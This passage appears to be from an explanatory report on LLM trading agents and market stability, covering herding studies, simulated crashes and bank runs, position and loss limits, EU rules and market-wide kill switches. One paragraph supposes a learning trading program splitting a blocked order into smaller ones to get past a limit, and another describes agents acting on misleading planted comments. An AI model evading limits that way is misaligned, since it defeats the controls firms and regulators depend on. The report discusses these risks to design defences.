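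Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimate that the real figure for leading LLMs is about half. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed each model's response to the gap between price and true value, and compared what remained. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. Firms might therefore gain little diversity by choosing different suppliers.

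That conclusion is tentative. The seven models make 21 pairs, but these overlap, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons. What remained also included responses to trends and analysts' opinions, and similar responses to the same information are not necessarily mistakes.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that LLM traders brought prices closer to true value than random traders did. The result reversed when every agent repeatedly read comments saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only LLM agents traded, the pricing error then reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed bad instructions.

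The three models Wang and Saxena tested responded similarly to news but differently to prices. After an unsourced report that a company was under investigation, the DeepSeek and Google models sold in every case, and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases. Without such a report, OpenAI's model never traded, DeepSeek's often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Google's sometimes bought. The table shows what happened when agents using each model joined a simulated crash roughly the size of the 2010 crash.

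| Agents in the market | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 800 using OpenAI's model | 9.2% |
| 800 using Google's model | 11.6% |
| 200 using DeepSeek's model | 13.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek's model | 17.3% |
| 800 using DeepSeek's model | 23.7% |

Each agent managed 300 shares worth $100 each, so 400 agents held $12 million of stock. Four hundred agents is less than 0.3% of the number of agent accounts at Robinhood, but to match this setup, they would all have to own the same thinly traded share and use the same model.

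These results seem to conflict with the European Central Bank study, in which identical LLMs disagreed. A likely explanation is that LLMs act alike when the information they share points clearly in one direction, and disagree when the right choice depends on guessing what others will do. An alarming headline is therefore more likely to make them sell together than an unexplained fall in price would be.

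Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found that agents can also misjudge what others will do. They simulated a bank with 15 depositors that all used the same LLM, and repeated this with seven models. The bank failed in 77% of runs, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed. In a similar simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, 83% of runs ended in failure.

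When depositors could form coalitions that required members to stay for a time, bank failures fell to 26%. Coalitions and other agreements worked best when many agents joined early, before withdrawals sped up. This partly supports agreements that commit market makers to keep quoting. But the researchers made the bank fragile enough for its depositors' choices to matter, so 77% isn't an estimate of how often real banks would fail.

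*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about LLM traders. In a standard laboratory market, LLMs generally priced the asset close to its true value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 LLMs and found much more varied behaviour. Markets that mixed several models could swing widely without any outside shock, and agents that raised their own profits sometimes made prices more volatile. Using a variety of models may therefore prevent agents from all selling at once but still leave the market volatile.

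### Limits work whatever chose the order

The best argument that existing controls are enough is that a firm can cap a strategy's orders, position and losses without understanding the strategy. A hard block at 50,000 shares, for example, stops an order for 60,000 whether a person, a formula or an LLM chose it.

Wang and Saxena's simulation supports this argument. They added an automatic freeze on the agents' new orders after an unusually sharp fall, and limits on each agent's position and losses. Together these controls removed the agents' effect on the crash, and neither relied on the LLM to decide when to stop.

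The limits have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM. These were research prototypes that weren't connected to a broker, so anyone who connects one will have to add the limits.

A learning program may also find a way round a limit simply because doing so increases its reward. If it earns a reward for selling and a limit blocks its order for 60,000 shares, it may learn that two orders for 30,000 get through. Checks on running totals address this, as they do for traders who split their orders.

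Firms may also need to set their limits at different levels for algorithms that learn. ESMA expects firms setting pre-trade controls to consider the full range of signals their algorithms might act on, and whether the technology behind those signals is deterministic (always gives the same output for the same input). A firm might normally cap order size a little above the largest order a strategy has needed. Past orders are a weaker guide for a learned strategy, so the firm should give more weight to how large an order the firm and the market could handle.

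EU law adds few rules specifically for AI trading. MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI, though ESMA wants regulators to check how firms cover it in their annual self-assessments. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, doesn't currently include algorithmic trading in its list of high-risk uses, which are subject to strict obligations. The EU reviews that list every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

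LLM agents are also slow. One widely used academic design takes about four minutes to make a decision, while existing controls can stop programs that act in millionths of a second. However, Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey presumably includes models not used for trading.

A more serious weakness is that limits usually apply to one customer or firm at a time. If 400 customers' agents each sell 300 shares, they sell 120,000 shares without any order exceeding 300. Exchange halts may not catch this either. When Wang and Saxena modelled the US price bands for individual shares, the bands never triggered a halt in 300 runs where agents reacted to the same false report. A broker could help by adding up the orders for a share from all customers whose agents use the same model, and slowing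 those orders when the total becomes large for that share.

### A market-wide stop for AI

Breeden doubts that it will be practical to keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated ways of governing agents and assigning responsibility may be needed. This would change professional trading less than it seems, because nobody there approves child orders one by one now. A Robinhood customer could probably approve every order from an agent that decides once every four minutes, but having to do so would remove most of the benefit of using the agent.

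She also raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This is a research question rather than a formal proposal. Other questions include whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

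The Bank of England is studying herding with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the BIS Innovation Hub. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM-based portfolio managers will trade under the same conditions as managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

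Anand and colleagues also suggest that circuit breakers may help limit panic selling by AI investors. A halt for all traders would be easier to design than one for AI alone, which would require exchanges to identify the orders that came from AI. It is unclear whether an order from a conventional algorithm acting on an AI signal should count as an AI order.

Halting only the AI agents could also make a crash worse. It works in Wang and Saxena's simulation because the agents are selling while other traders keep buying. If AI agents were supplying most of the buy orders, halting them would have the same effect as a mass withdrawal by market makers.

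A narrower stop might be useful if a popular model turned out to have a serious defect. Regulators could ask brokers to block agents that use the model, or its supplier could switch it off. Either step would stop many firms at once, including some halfway through a hedge. An ordinary outage at the supplier could do the same, so any firm that trades with a rented model needs a tested way to hedge or close its positions without it.
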